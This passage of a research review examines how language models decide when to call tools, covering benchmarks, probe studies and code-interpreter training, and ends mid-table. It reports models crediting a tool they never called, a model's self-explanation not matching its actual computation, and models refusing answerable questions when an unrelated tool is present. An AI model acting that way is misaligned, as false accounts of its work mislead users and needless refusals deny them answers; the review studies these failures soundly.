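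These failures happened even though the models, unlike Chen's, had clear instructions about when to call a tool. The finance prompt, which Soni prints in full, instructs the model to call a tool rather than answer from memory whenever the user wants a specific value. It also states that the tool's result is the truth even when it contradicts the model's memory.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are almost the same size and received identical prompts, but on the controls Llama called a tool 77.73% of the time and Qwen never did. Soni reports control accuracy of 98.00% for Qwen and 8.91% for Llama. Most of this gap comes from the calls themselves, because any call on a control counts as a failure even if the final answer is right, so the gap doesn't show that Llama knew less. The smaller Llama model called tools only slightly more often than the larger one. Soni concludes that a model's family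 and training matter more here than its size.

The skip label probably covers too much. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98% of the questions that didn't need one, so it should almost never skip, yet it was labeled as skipping 21% of the calls it did need. The label includes refusals and calls that the model writes as ordinary text, which the software never runs. Both judging models are also instructed to count a call to the wrong tool as a skip, and their two votes are enough to decide the label. The share of tasks on which models chose to answer from memory is therefore lower than the skip rate, by an amount that the paper doesn't give.

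Two small models that Soni left out of the main comparison, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, made no valid tool calls on the tasks that needed one, though a fault in the software that reads the calls may explain part of Mistral's result. Some of their answers still began by crediting a tool and then gave a believable figure, so a user who saw only the answer would think the model had looked the figure up. The prompt asks for answers in that format, and these models followed it without making the call.

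How often models ignored a tool's result also varied by subject. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity under the fixed rules, which are stricter than the judging models. Soni suggests that models have stronger memories of share prices and company values, which compete with the tool's result.

ToolFailBench gives good evidence that models fail to follow a simple rule about when to look something up. It gives much less evidence about calculation, where deciding whether a call is worthwhile first requires an estimate of the model's own ability. A model could do perfectly on the benchmark's lookups and still have GPT-4o's trouble multiplying medium-length numbers.

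### Calls that the model didn't need

Most of the 19 models almost never called a tool on Soni's controls, which asked for explanations and definitions. Unneeded calls are far more common when the question is a calculation and the tool is Python. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured such calls in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, using the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of primary-school mathematics problems.

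Each of 16 models first answered every problem eight times without tools. Problems that a model got right at least half the time counted as simple for that model, and the rest as complex. The models then attempted all the problems again with Python available and chose whether to use it.

| Group of models | Simple problems, no tool | Simple problems, Python available | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem |
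|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 93.20% | 86.40% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Four models trained to use Python | 93.21% | 89.92% | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Six general downloadable models | 95.75% | 81.27% | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The three groups averaged about 0.93 Python calls per simple problem. The models called Python nearly as often on problems they could do as on problems they couldn't. Accuracy on the simple problems also fell in every group, with the worst drop in Llama 3.2 3B, from 88.58% to 39.43%.

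The size of these losses is uncertain because a problem that a model gets right about half the time can be classed as simple or complex by chance. Problems classed as simple this way look easier than they are, so their scores tend to fall on a second test, with or without a tool. Scores on the complex problems tend to rise for the same reason, which makes the tool look more helpful there. This bias affects every comparison in the table, but it can't explain large drops like Llama's.

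Some scores also look wrong. The results list Claude Haiku 4.5 without tools as failing at least half of its attempts on 959 of the 1,319 problems, compared with 227 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. A current model can solve nearly all of these problems, so the software may have misread many of Claude's answers or cut them off.

GPT-5.2's accuracy on simple problems fell from 99.28% to 95.01%, but it made only about one call for every ten problems. To cause the whole drop, the calls would have had to turn right answers into wrong ones on more than 40% of the problems where the model made one. It is hard to believe that Python programs doing primary-school arithmetic would fail that often. Either the scoring was wrong, or having the tool available changed some of the answers GPT-5.2 gave without calling it.

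Zeng and colleagues also measured how often models called tools that had nothing to do with the question. The leading models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and the downloadable models 62.5%.

### Two explanations for overuse

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes. They call the first a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that models misjudge what they can do without help. To measure this ability more precisely, they had models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools. They then grouped the problems by the share of correct answers and counted the tool calls in each group.

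Models did not make fewer tool calls as their success rate without tools rose, which suggests that they don't accurately estimate their own limits. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B still made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time. Having the tool tended to lower its accuracy on these easy problems and helped most on problems it got right 20% to 40% of the time. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they almost never got right, so the same model can overuse a tool on easy questions and underuse it on hard ones. Zeng and colleagues think that models skip these calls because they wrongly treat the problem as already solved.

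Zeng's argument has the same weakness as Chen's. Chen inferred from missing calls that GPT-4o overestimated its own reasoning, and Zeng infers from extra calls that other models underestimate theirs. Both could be right about different models, but the calls show only that the models' behaviour doesn't match their ability, not how the models estimated that ability. A model that makes calls out of habit, without any such estimate, would produce the same data.

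The second cause is the reward that models receive in training. Many companies and researchers train models on problems with checkable answers and reward them only for the final result, with no penalty for tool calls. Under the decision rule in the section on theory, a model should then call a tool whenever doing so improves its chance of a right answer, however slightly. Zeng and colleagues observed a 7-billion-parameter model go from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8 as this kind of training continued. The problems came from a hard mathematics competition, and the training also made the models much more accurate, so some of the extra calls were probably useful.

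This cause can apply even when a model estimates its own ability accurately. A model could correctly predict that it can add two small numbers without a tool and still call Python, because nothing in its training discouraged the call.

The two proposed remedies address these two causes. One trains the model to prefer correct solutions with few tool calls over solutions with many. This cut one model's calls by 82.8% and slightly raised its accuracy. The other subtracts a small amount from the model's reward each time it calls a tool. This cut calls by 60% to 67% in two models and changed their accuracy by about one percentage point.

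### When an unused tool stops a model from answering

GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy with so few calls suggests that a tool can affect answers even when the model doesn't use it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested this directly in *When Tools Get in the Way* (September 2026). They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, each with one tool. The first question in a pair needs the tool, such as what the weather in Paris is now. The second is on the same subject, but the tool can't answer it, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

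Six models answered the second question once without the tool and once with it available. The prompt didn't tell them to use the tool or to avoid it. A language model judged whether each answer was correct. The last column gives the results with an extra instruction, described below.

| Model | No tool | Unneeded tool available | Share of questions with a call | Tool available, with the instruction |
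|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| All six | 98.2% | 63.5% | 24.6% | 88.0% |

With the tool available, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed on 76.6% of the questions but called the tool on only 7.8%, so it failed without making a call on at least 68.8%. Unneeded calls therefore can't explain most of its failures. Llama 3.3 called the tool on 76% of the questions, so its calls could account for all its failures.

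In one example, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, without a tool. With a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues think that models like this one treat the tool as a limit on what they may answer. The results by subject fit this explanation fairly well. One of the largest drops in accuracy was in calculus, where the tool could compute definite integrals but the questions asked for indefinite ones. Median accuracy was only 37% on those questions, compared with 91% on questions about units of measurement.

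The average of 63.5% depends heavily on which models the team chose. Two of the six lost almost nothing, and three of the four that lost a lot come from the same Gemini series. All six date from 2024 or 2025. The judge was also a Gemini model, though short factual answers left little room for bias. The team asked each question only once per condition, but the largest drops are far too big to be due to chance.

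A successful tool call earlier in the same conversation fixed some errors but introduced others. The team had each model answer the first question of a pair with the tool, then asked the second. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool became available, but they got 232 questions wrong that they had answered correctly with the tool available and no earlier call.

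To correct the misunderstanding, Paturi and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt saying that tools are optional, that they don't limit what the model may answer, and that the model should call one only when a question needs the information it provides. This raised the share of correct answers to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Flash-Lite still failed on more than a third of the questions.

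The instruction had a cost on the questions that do need the tool. The table shows the change for each model.

| Model | Called the needed tool | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.8% → 90.0% | 78.8% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% → 97.4% | 98.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.2% → 98.6% | 95.4% → 86.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% → 72.4% | 84.6% → 79.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% → 89.8% | 86.0% → 85.4% |
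| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 99.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% |

gpt-oss-20b had hardly suffered from the unneeded tool, so the instruction gained it almost nothing, and it now skipped more than a quarter of the calls it needed. The paper sees this as a trade-off between two kinds of failure. That fits gpt-oss-20b and Grok. It doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro, which called the tool as often as before but got 43 more questions wrong, or Llama, which improved greatly on both kinds of question. A developer would have to test such an instruction on the particular model, including on questions where the tool is necessary.

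These tools were narrow, and most of them looked up facts. The experiment didn't include a code interpreter, which can do many more things, so a model may be less likely to treat it as a limit on what it can answer. The main lesson for tests of tool use is that they should score whether the model answers the question, as well as whether it avoids unneeded calls. A test that checked only for unneeded calls would give Flash-Lite about 92%, even though it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions.

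### Misjudging the need or failing to act on it

Suppose a model answers 4,738 × 6,259 without calling its interpreter and gets it wrong. It may have estimated that it would be right, as Chen and colleagues suppose of GPT-4o. Or it may have registered that the product was too hard and answered directly anyway, which would be a knowing-doing gap. The question, the missing call and the wrong answer are the same in both cases, so they don't show which one happened.

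More questions of the same kind can show how often the model skips a call it needs, and on which questions, but not why. If the model called the tool steadily more often as the numbers got longer, that would suggest that something in it responds to difficulty, but it could be responding to length alone. Even a model that estimated its own accuracy very well could call at the wrong times if that estimate had little influence on its choice.

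Asking the model is more informative, but its reply is another output and may not explain its behaviour. GPT-3.5 rated text above code but used code when given a free choice, so at least one of those behaviours didn't reflect a stable view of its ability. Similarly, Flash-Lite's statement that it could only provide weather information may describe what stopped it from answering, or it may be a plausible sentence produced after something else had stopped it.

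The right remedy depends on why the model fails to call the tool. A model that misjudges its ability needs better estimates, which might come from training it on its own record of right and wrong answers. More accurate estimates would do little for a model that already has good ones but doesn't act on them. Its developers would need to strengthen the connection between the estimate and the call, or have the surrounding software read the estimate and make the call itself. To tell which problem a model has, researchers need to measure the estimate inside the network before the model writes anything.

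## Measurements inside the model

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Activations pass each layer's results to the next, so researchers who record them can look for information that the finished answer doesn't show, such as the method the model used or whether it internally represented a question as too hard for it.

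### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers when it answers directly. They approximated its internal computation with "features", components that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and tracked which features activated which others.

For 36 + 59, Claude used two paths in parallel:

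- **Approximate size:** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. But when asked how it got that answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The trace of that conversation showed the same two paths as before.

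The researchers think Claude learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training adjusted the network until its answers were right. Its explanation therefore need not describe how it calculates.

The last-digit path affects what Claude writes. The same path was active when Claude predicted 1995 as the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

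Claude's sum was correct, but the example shows that a model can describe a method correctly without using it. The method it did use is hard to extend to longer numbers. For 4,738 + 6,259, a sum near 11,000 that ends in 7 could be 10,987, 10,997 or 11,007, so the model would need some other way to find the middle digits.

The traces are simplified and cover only a few prompts, but later work also suggests that models' accounts of themselves are unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models describe themselves consistently, but that the descriptions fit other models about as well as they fit the models that gave them.

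### Are explaining and calculating kept apart?

Zhang looked for a similar separation across 250 arithmetic problems, each written in three forms. These were an instruction for working out the answer, an equation (such as 56 × 76 = 4,256), and a worded result (such as a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days makes 4,256 in total). Zhang fed them all to LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and compared the average activations. The instructions formed their own group, while the equations and worded results lay closer to each other.

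Zhang concludes that models explain and calculate through separate pathways, and that their architecture prevents them from connecting the two. The measurement doesn't show this, because in Zhang's examples the equation and the worded result both contain the answer, while the instruction describes a procedure. The instruction should therefore produce different activations from the other two, whether or not the network can connect them. A better test would change the activations that represent the method and check whether the calculation changes too, as Anthropic's researchers did with the journal citation.

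The theoretical arguments for an architectural limit are also weak:

- Zhang wrongly places multiplication outside TC⁰, the class of problems that a transformer can solve in a direct answer.
- Zhang argues that attention can only average the tokens it reads, so it can't produce anything new. But attention multiplies each token's activations by learned weights before averaging them, so the result can differ from all the inputs.
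- Zhang points out that the network's other main component, the feed-forward layers, can't compute x × y exactly. But the model only has to make the right token the most probable one. For numbers up to a fixed length, a close enough approximation will do that.

Zhang also found that activations during a calculation gradually became more similar to those of the final layer, and took this as a sign that the model fits stored patterns together. A network running an exact algorithm over many layers could show the same gradual change.

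Bai and colleagues analyzed a transformer that had learned to multiply, although models with standard training had not. This is the best evidence against an architectural limit, and it suggests that training is the main obstacle, at least for multiplications of that size.

### What a probe is

Tracing a calculation takes a lot of work for each prompt, but researchers can run a probe on thousands of prompts to answer a narrower question. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict one fact from a model's activations, such as whether the model will get a question wrong. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether a tool call a model has just written contains an error.

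To find out whether a model registers that it needs a tool, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They have the model answer many questions without tools and label each question "tool needed" or "not needed" according to the results.
2. They run the model on the same questions and record its activations at a chosen point, often the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
3. They train the probe on some of the questions. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and converts the total into a probability. The language model itself doesn't change.
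4. They test the probe on the remaining questions.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. If only 20 of 100 questions need a tool, a probe that always predicts "not needed" is 80% accurate but useless. So researchers often report one of two other scores.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe ranks questions by whether they need a tool. It is the probability that the probe scores a random question that needs a tool higher than a random question that doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

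**The Matthews correlation coefficient**, or MCC, measures how well the probe's yes-or-no predictions match the labels. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct "needed" and "not needed" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose a probe finds 14 of the 20 questions that need a tool and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80. Its accuracy is 86%, only a little better than the 80% from always predicting "not needed", but its MCC is 0.58. Cheng and colleagues treat 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate to good and anything higher as good to strong.

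### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng and colleagues used probes to find out why models call tools at the wrong times. They tested two Qwen3 models and two Llama models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, from 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools, to determine whether it needed one. It then answered every question once more with a calculator or a search tool available.

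The table shows how often each model's choice differed from its measured need, as a share of all questions.

| Model | Arithmetic: needed call skipped | Arithmetic: unneeded call made | Arithmetic: total | Facts: needed call skipped | Facts: unneeded call made | Facts: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% |
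| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% |

The models' biases differed. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator and underused search, while Qwen3-4B did the reverse. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of those where it didn't, which is worse than calling it at random.

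These figures depend on the strict definition of need, which counts a question as needing a tool if the model fails it at least once in ten attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once. With five attempts instead of ten, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a calculator fell from 32.0% to 26.2%.

Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict whether a model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. On arithmetic, the probe for need exceeded an MCC of 0.4 in many of the middle and later layers of most models, but it did so in far fewer layers on the factual questions. The probe for calls did well in almost all layers on both tasks.

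The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, so the researchers could compare the two probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the Qwen models, the directions for need and call partly agreed in some middle layers on arithmetic. But in the late layers at the last token, where the model selects its next token, they were nearly at right angles in all four models. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B gave the same result, with similarities of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on facts in its final layer.

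The near-right angle between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence of a broken connection than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. And if a model's calls have little to do with its needs, accurate probes for the two will tend to point in different directions. The angle is therefore partly another measure of the mismatch in behaviour.

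### Where the mismatch arises

Cheng and colleagues next asked whether models fail to recognise a need for a tool or fail to act on it. For Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they treated the probe's prediction as what the model recognised, and compared it with the actual need and the actual call. In most of the mismatches, the prediction was right and the model's action contradicted it, even when the prediction was nearly certain. They conclude that models mostly recognise when they need a tool but fail to call it.

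The method favours the conclusion that most errors occur between recognising a need and acting on it. The researchers trained the probe to predict the true need, so its predictions are as accurate as the activations allow. Counting those predictions as the model's own recognition can overstate how well the model recognises need, because the probe may have found information that the model never combines into a judgement.

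They also used software to force a tool call when the probe predicted that the model needed the tool, and to block calls otherwise. The table shows the mismatch on questions the probe hadn't seen in training. The last column, calculated from the full set of questions, shows what the mismatch would be if the model never called the tool.

| Model and task | Model decides | Probe decides | Never calling |
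|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The probe was most useful for Llama's arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B's arithmetic, most of the improvement could have come from removing the calculator, because the model rarely needed it. The mismatch rate also gives equal weight to skipping a needed call and making an unnecessary one, although the consequences usually differ.

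The results were different when the models first had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether they needed a tool. Their answers barely matched their actual needs, with an MCC between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic, and Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every factual question. Yet on arithmetic the models then acted on their answers at least 80% of the time. So when a model has to state a judgement, it fails mainly because the judgement is wrong. Asking the question also changed whether the model called the tool in 18% to 49% of cases, so the answers don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't been asked.

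### What switches a call on

A probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Cheng and colleagues did this with the direction for the call. On arithmetic, pushing the activations one way produced all the needed calls that two models had skipped, and pushing them the other way removed at least 94.5% of the unneeded ones. They did not test the direction for need this way, because no visible output shows what a model has recognised. The evidence about need is therefore only correlational.

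Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied how Qwen3-8B chooses between calling a tool and answering in text. They wrote pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", kept the pairs where the model called a tool for one and answered in text for the other, and averaged the difference in activations at layer 24. Adding this average difference to the model's activations on new "discuss" requests produced a call every time, and subtracting it on "write" requests prevented every call. In long customer-service conversations where the model had at least 16 tools, adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls.

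The prompt largely determined how the switch was set. For neutral requests, the probability of a tool call was about 85%, mainly because of the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call. Calls nearly disappeared when the researchers removed that part, and the model almost always called a tool when they kept only that part, whatever verb the request used.

These results fit the idea that models call tools out of habit. They may also help explain why Qwen3-8B used a calculator on so many problems it could solve without one. But Gong and colleagues varied the wording of requests, not their difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show how much a real need for help affects the switch.

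### When2Tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, makes a stronger claim than Cheng's paper and tests it on more varied tasks. The team built a benchmark called When2Tool, with 2,700 test tasks in 18 simulated environments. Fifteen environments need at most a simple lookup or calculation, and three involve chains of three dependent steps. The tasks cover three reasons for needing a tool:

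- **Scale:** The model knows the operation, but the numbers may be too large. The tasks range from 20 + 20 to multiplying numbers in the billions and trillions.
- **Knowledge:** The model may not know the fact. The tasks range from the capital of France to the dates of invented events, which no model could have learned.
- **Execution:** The model knows the rules but may lose its place. The tasks range from predicting what `print(2+3)` outputs to tracing a program through 20 or more rounds of a loop.

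Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models averaged 69.4%, 54.4% and 15.5% on the three levels.

When given tools and no special instructions, the models called the tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues tried to correct this with prompts. Besides the neutral prompt, they tested four others, which told the models that they must use tools, should use them only if necessary, should use them sparingly because they were expensive, or should not use them at all. They also tested each of the five prompts with an instruction to reason first about whether a tool was necessary.

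The table shows the average change from the neutral prompt on the 15 simpler environments. The last row shows a probe-based method, described below.

| Method | Calls per task | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 |
| "Use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| "Use none" | −0.71 | −28.7 |
| Reasoning first, "only if necessary" | −0.82 | −15.8 |
| Reasoning first, "use sparingly" | −1.00 | −19.7 |
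| Reasoning first, "use none" | −1.08 | −24.2 |
| Probe&Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 |

Asking models to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. The stricter prompts also removed calls that the models needed. When the prompt asked for sparing use, accuracy fell by 11.3 points on easy tasks and 31.5 points on hard ones for each call removed per task.

The reasoning-first averages are poor mainly because of the two Llama models, which wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call. With the neutral prompt, reasoning first cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. This is a literal knowing-doing gap, although the cause may be that the models couldn't combine free text with the required format. Reasoning did help Qwen3-14B. When it was asked to use tools sparingly, its accuracy fell by 16.3 points without reasoning and 8.2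 points with it, and it made about half a call fewer per task either way.

### Probe&Prefill

Sun and colleagues then trained a probe for each model on 900 tasks, labelling each task by whether the model could solve it without tools. Each probe used the activations of every layer at the last token of the prompt. The probes' AUROCs on new tasks ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. The AUROC was above 0.92 even for the two Llama models that stopped calling tools when they reasoned first.

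The team used these probes in a method called Probe&Prefill. Before the model writes anything, the software reads its activations and computes the probability that the model needs a tool. If this is below a threshold, the software begins the model's reply with a sentence saying that the model can solve the task directly. Otherwise, the opening sentence says that the model needs a tool. The model then writes the rest of the reply and can still act against the opening sentence. The probe adds less than a millisecond.

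On average, the method cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. It worked much as intended for the four Qwen models, which made 21% to 52% fewer calls while their accuracy changed by between +0.1 and −4.0 points. The Llama results were mixed:

- **Llama 3.1 8B** lost 9.8 points. When the software forced the format of the reply instead of just suggesting it, the model kept its accuracy only if it made nearly as many calls as before.
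- **Llama 3.3 70B** gained 5.2 points. Its accuracy was about the same at every threshold, so the gain probably came from having an opening sentence at all and not from the probe's predictions.

On Qwen3-4B, the probe did better than two simpler signals when all three were compared at about 0.76 calls per task. Accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% when the software asked the model whether it could solve the task alone, and 85.6% when the software used the probability that the model would start a call. The activations therefore contained useful information that the model's own choice didn't reflect, though asking the model recovered some of it.

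### Why the signal looks stronger in one study

Sun and colleagues describe a clear signal that models fail to act on, while the one Cheng and colleagues describe is decent on arithmetic and inconsistent on facts. Part of the difference comes from the metrics, since an AUROC of 0.95 and an MCC of 0.4 are on different scales. But Sun's signal is still stronger when both are compared by MCC. The probe for Qwen3-4B classified 87.7% of Sun's tasks correctly, and the model could solve about half of them without a tool, which implies an MCC of roughly 0.75.

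The choice of tasks probably explains most of the remaining difference. When2Tool deliberately includes both trivial and impossible tasks, and the two usually look different, as with a question about the capital of France and one about the coolant class of an invented task force. TruthfulQA questions contain few such clues. Sun and colleagues' probes also did much worse on six sets of ordinary search questions, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84.

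The labels and the probes also differ. One failure in ten runs can change a label in Cheng's data, so chance partly determines the labels of questions that a model nearly always gets right, and a probe can't predict that part. Sun's probes combined all the layers, whereas each of Cheng's used one. This mattered less, since using only the middle layer lowered the AUROC for Qwen3-4B from 0.948 to 0.916.

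### Self-knowledge or the look of the question

The most serious objection to both studies is that the probes may detect how hard a question looks. A model's activations encode the question, including the length of the numbers and the operation. If a model usually fails at three-digit multiplication, a probe can learn to predict "tool needed" whenever a question multiplies two three-digit numbers. The probe would then have learned the model's limits from the labels, even if the model has no estimate of them.

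Defining need separately for each model doesn't remove this problem, because researchers also train a new probe for each model. Each probe can learn the number of digits at which its model starts to fail, such as three for one model and five for another.

Both studies lack a control described in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026): a second classifier trained only on visible features of the prompt, such as its length, subject and keywords. The probe is evidence of something inside the model only to the extent that it predicts errors better than this classifier. A simpler version would test whether the probe still predicts which problems the model gets wrong when they all look alike, such as products of two three-digit numbers.

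As a partial check, Sun and colleagues trained another probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At nearly the same number of calls, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the original. The difference is small, and the easy-or-hard probe had fewer training examples. They acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out surface cues.

Other evidence suggests that surface cues explain only part of the probes' accuracy. Probes trained on When2Tool still had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 on the ordinary search questions, where the length of numbers is little help. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier that used only the words and lengths of trivia questions and answers barely beat chance at predicting whether a model would change its answer, while probes on the activations did better. The activations may therefore contain some information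 about which facts a model can recall. But surface cues are most informative for arithmetic, where Cheng's signal was also strongest.

This objection matters less for practical use. Software can still call a calculator based on a probe that only measures the length of numbers, although a simple rule about length might work as well.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Even if a probe finds a real estimate of the model's ability, the model may not use it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) discusses models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Their activations can reveal which tool fits a request, but the models rarely write the correct call. They haven't learned to act on that information, so it would be odd to say they ignore their own knowledge.

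A probe can also outperform a model's answers simply because the model is biased toward one answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small Qwen3 model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The margin by which the model scored "yes" above "no" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, and it separated them nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the probe.

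A badly placed cutoff could also explain some tool overuse. A model's probability of calling a tool might rise when it needs one but be too high on every question. Sun's comparison on Qwen3-4B tests this, because one of the signals was the model's own probability of starting a call, with the cutoff moved. That signal gave 85.6% accuracy, nearly five points less than the probe at the same number of calls, so the cutoff is unlikely to be the whole problem for that model.

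To show that a model estimates its own ability but fails to act on the estimate, researchers would have to change that estimate. They could raise or lower it on questions of equal difficulty and check whether anything else changes, such as the confidence the model expresses. If its expressed confidence changed but its tool calls didn't, the model would have a knowing-doing gap in the strict sense. If nothing else changed, the probe had probably found information that the model doesn't use in its judgement. The same experiment would help test the overconfidence hypothesis about GPT-4o, but outside researchers can't run it because OpenAI doesn't release the model's weights.

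All the models in these tool studies have downloadable weights and at most 70 billion parameters, and they are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Most of the probes read the activations before the model writes its first token. A model that reasons at length before choosing can form its estimate while it reasons, so a probe at the end of the prompt could miss it.

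## Training models to choose when to run code

Probe&Prefill, the method in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, steers a model's tool calls without changing its weights. Training instead changes them so that the model makes better choices about tool calls on its own.

In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect solutions that run code at sensible points and train the model to predict them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with a working interpreter, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Researchers often start with imitation, because if the model rarely writes a usable program, there are few successful uses of code to reinforce.

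Imitation can teach a model to run code at the wrong times, because the examples usually come from another model, and a question that one model can answer without code may be too hard for another. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training the model on its own successes and failures.

### One training episode

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers below 1,000 whose digits add up to 10.

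1. The model writes some reasoning, then a program that checks all 1,000 numbers.
2. As in any tool call, the software runs the program and adds the output, 63, to the text.
3. The model writes another program or gives its final answer.
4. The software compares the final answer with the known one and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.
5. The training algorithm subtracts the reward it expected on this problem. The difference is the advantage. If it is positive, the algorithm makes the tokens that the model wrote more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

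If attempts with code succeed more often than attempts without it, training makes the model more likely to generate the tokens that start a program, even though nobody labels each decision to run code as good or bad.

Step 5 skips the interpreter's output because the model didn't write it. Training on the "63" would teach the model to predict what programs print, and it might then write the output itself instead of waiting for the interpreter. After a failed attempt, training would also make the interpreter's output less likely, even if that output was correct.

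The same rule applies to imitation. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

L = −(1 / Σδⱼ) × Σ δⱼ log P(xⱼ | earlier tokens),

where δⱼ is 1 if token xⱼ is text or code that the model should learn to write, and 0 if it is interpreter output. In a 300-token solution with 20 tokens of output, the loss averages over the other 280. The output stays in the text, so the model still learns to use it when predicting later tokens.

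### ReTool

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), mostly from ByteDance, used both methods on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They began with written mathematics solutions that human experts and the model DeepSeek-R1 had checked. An automated process replaced hand calculations with code and its output, and the team discarded any rewritten solution that ended in a wrong answer. They trained the model on the remaining solutions for two passes, then used reinforcement learning with the reward of 1 or −1 and no extra reward for code that ran without errors.

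The main test was AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The model attempted each problem 32 times.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
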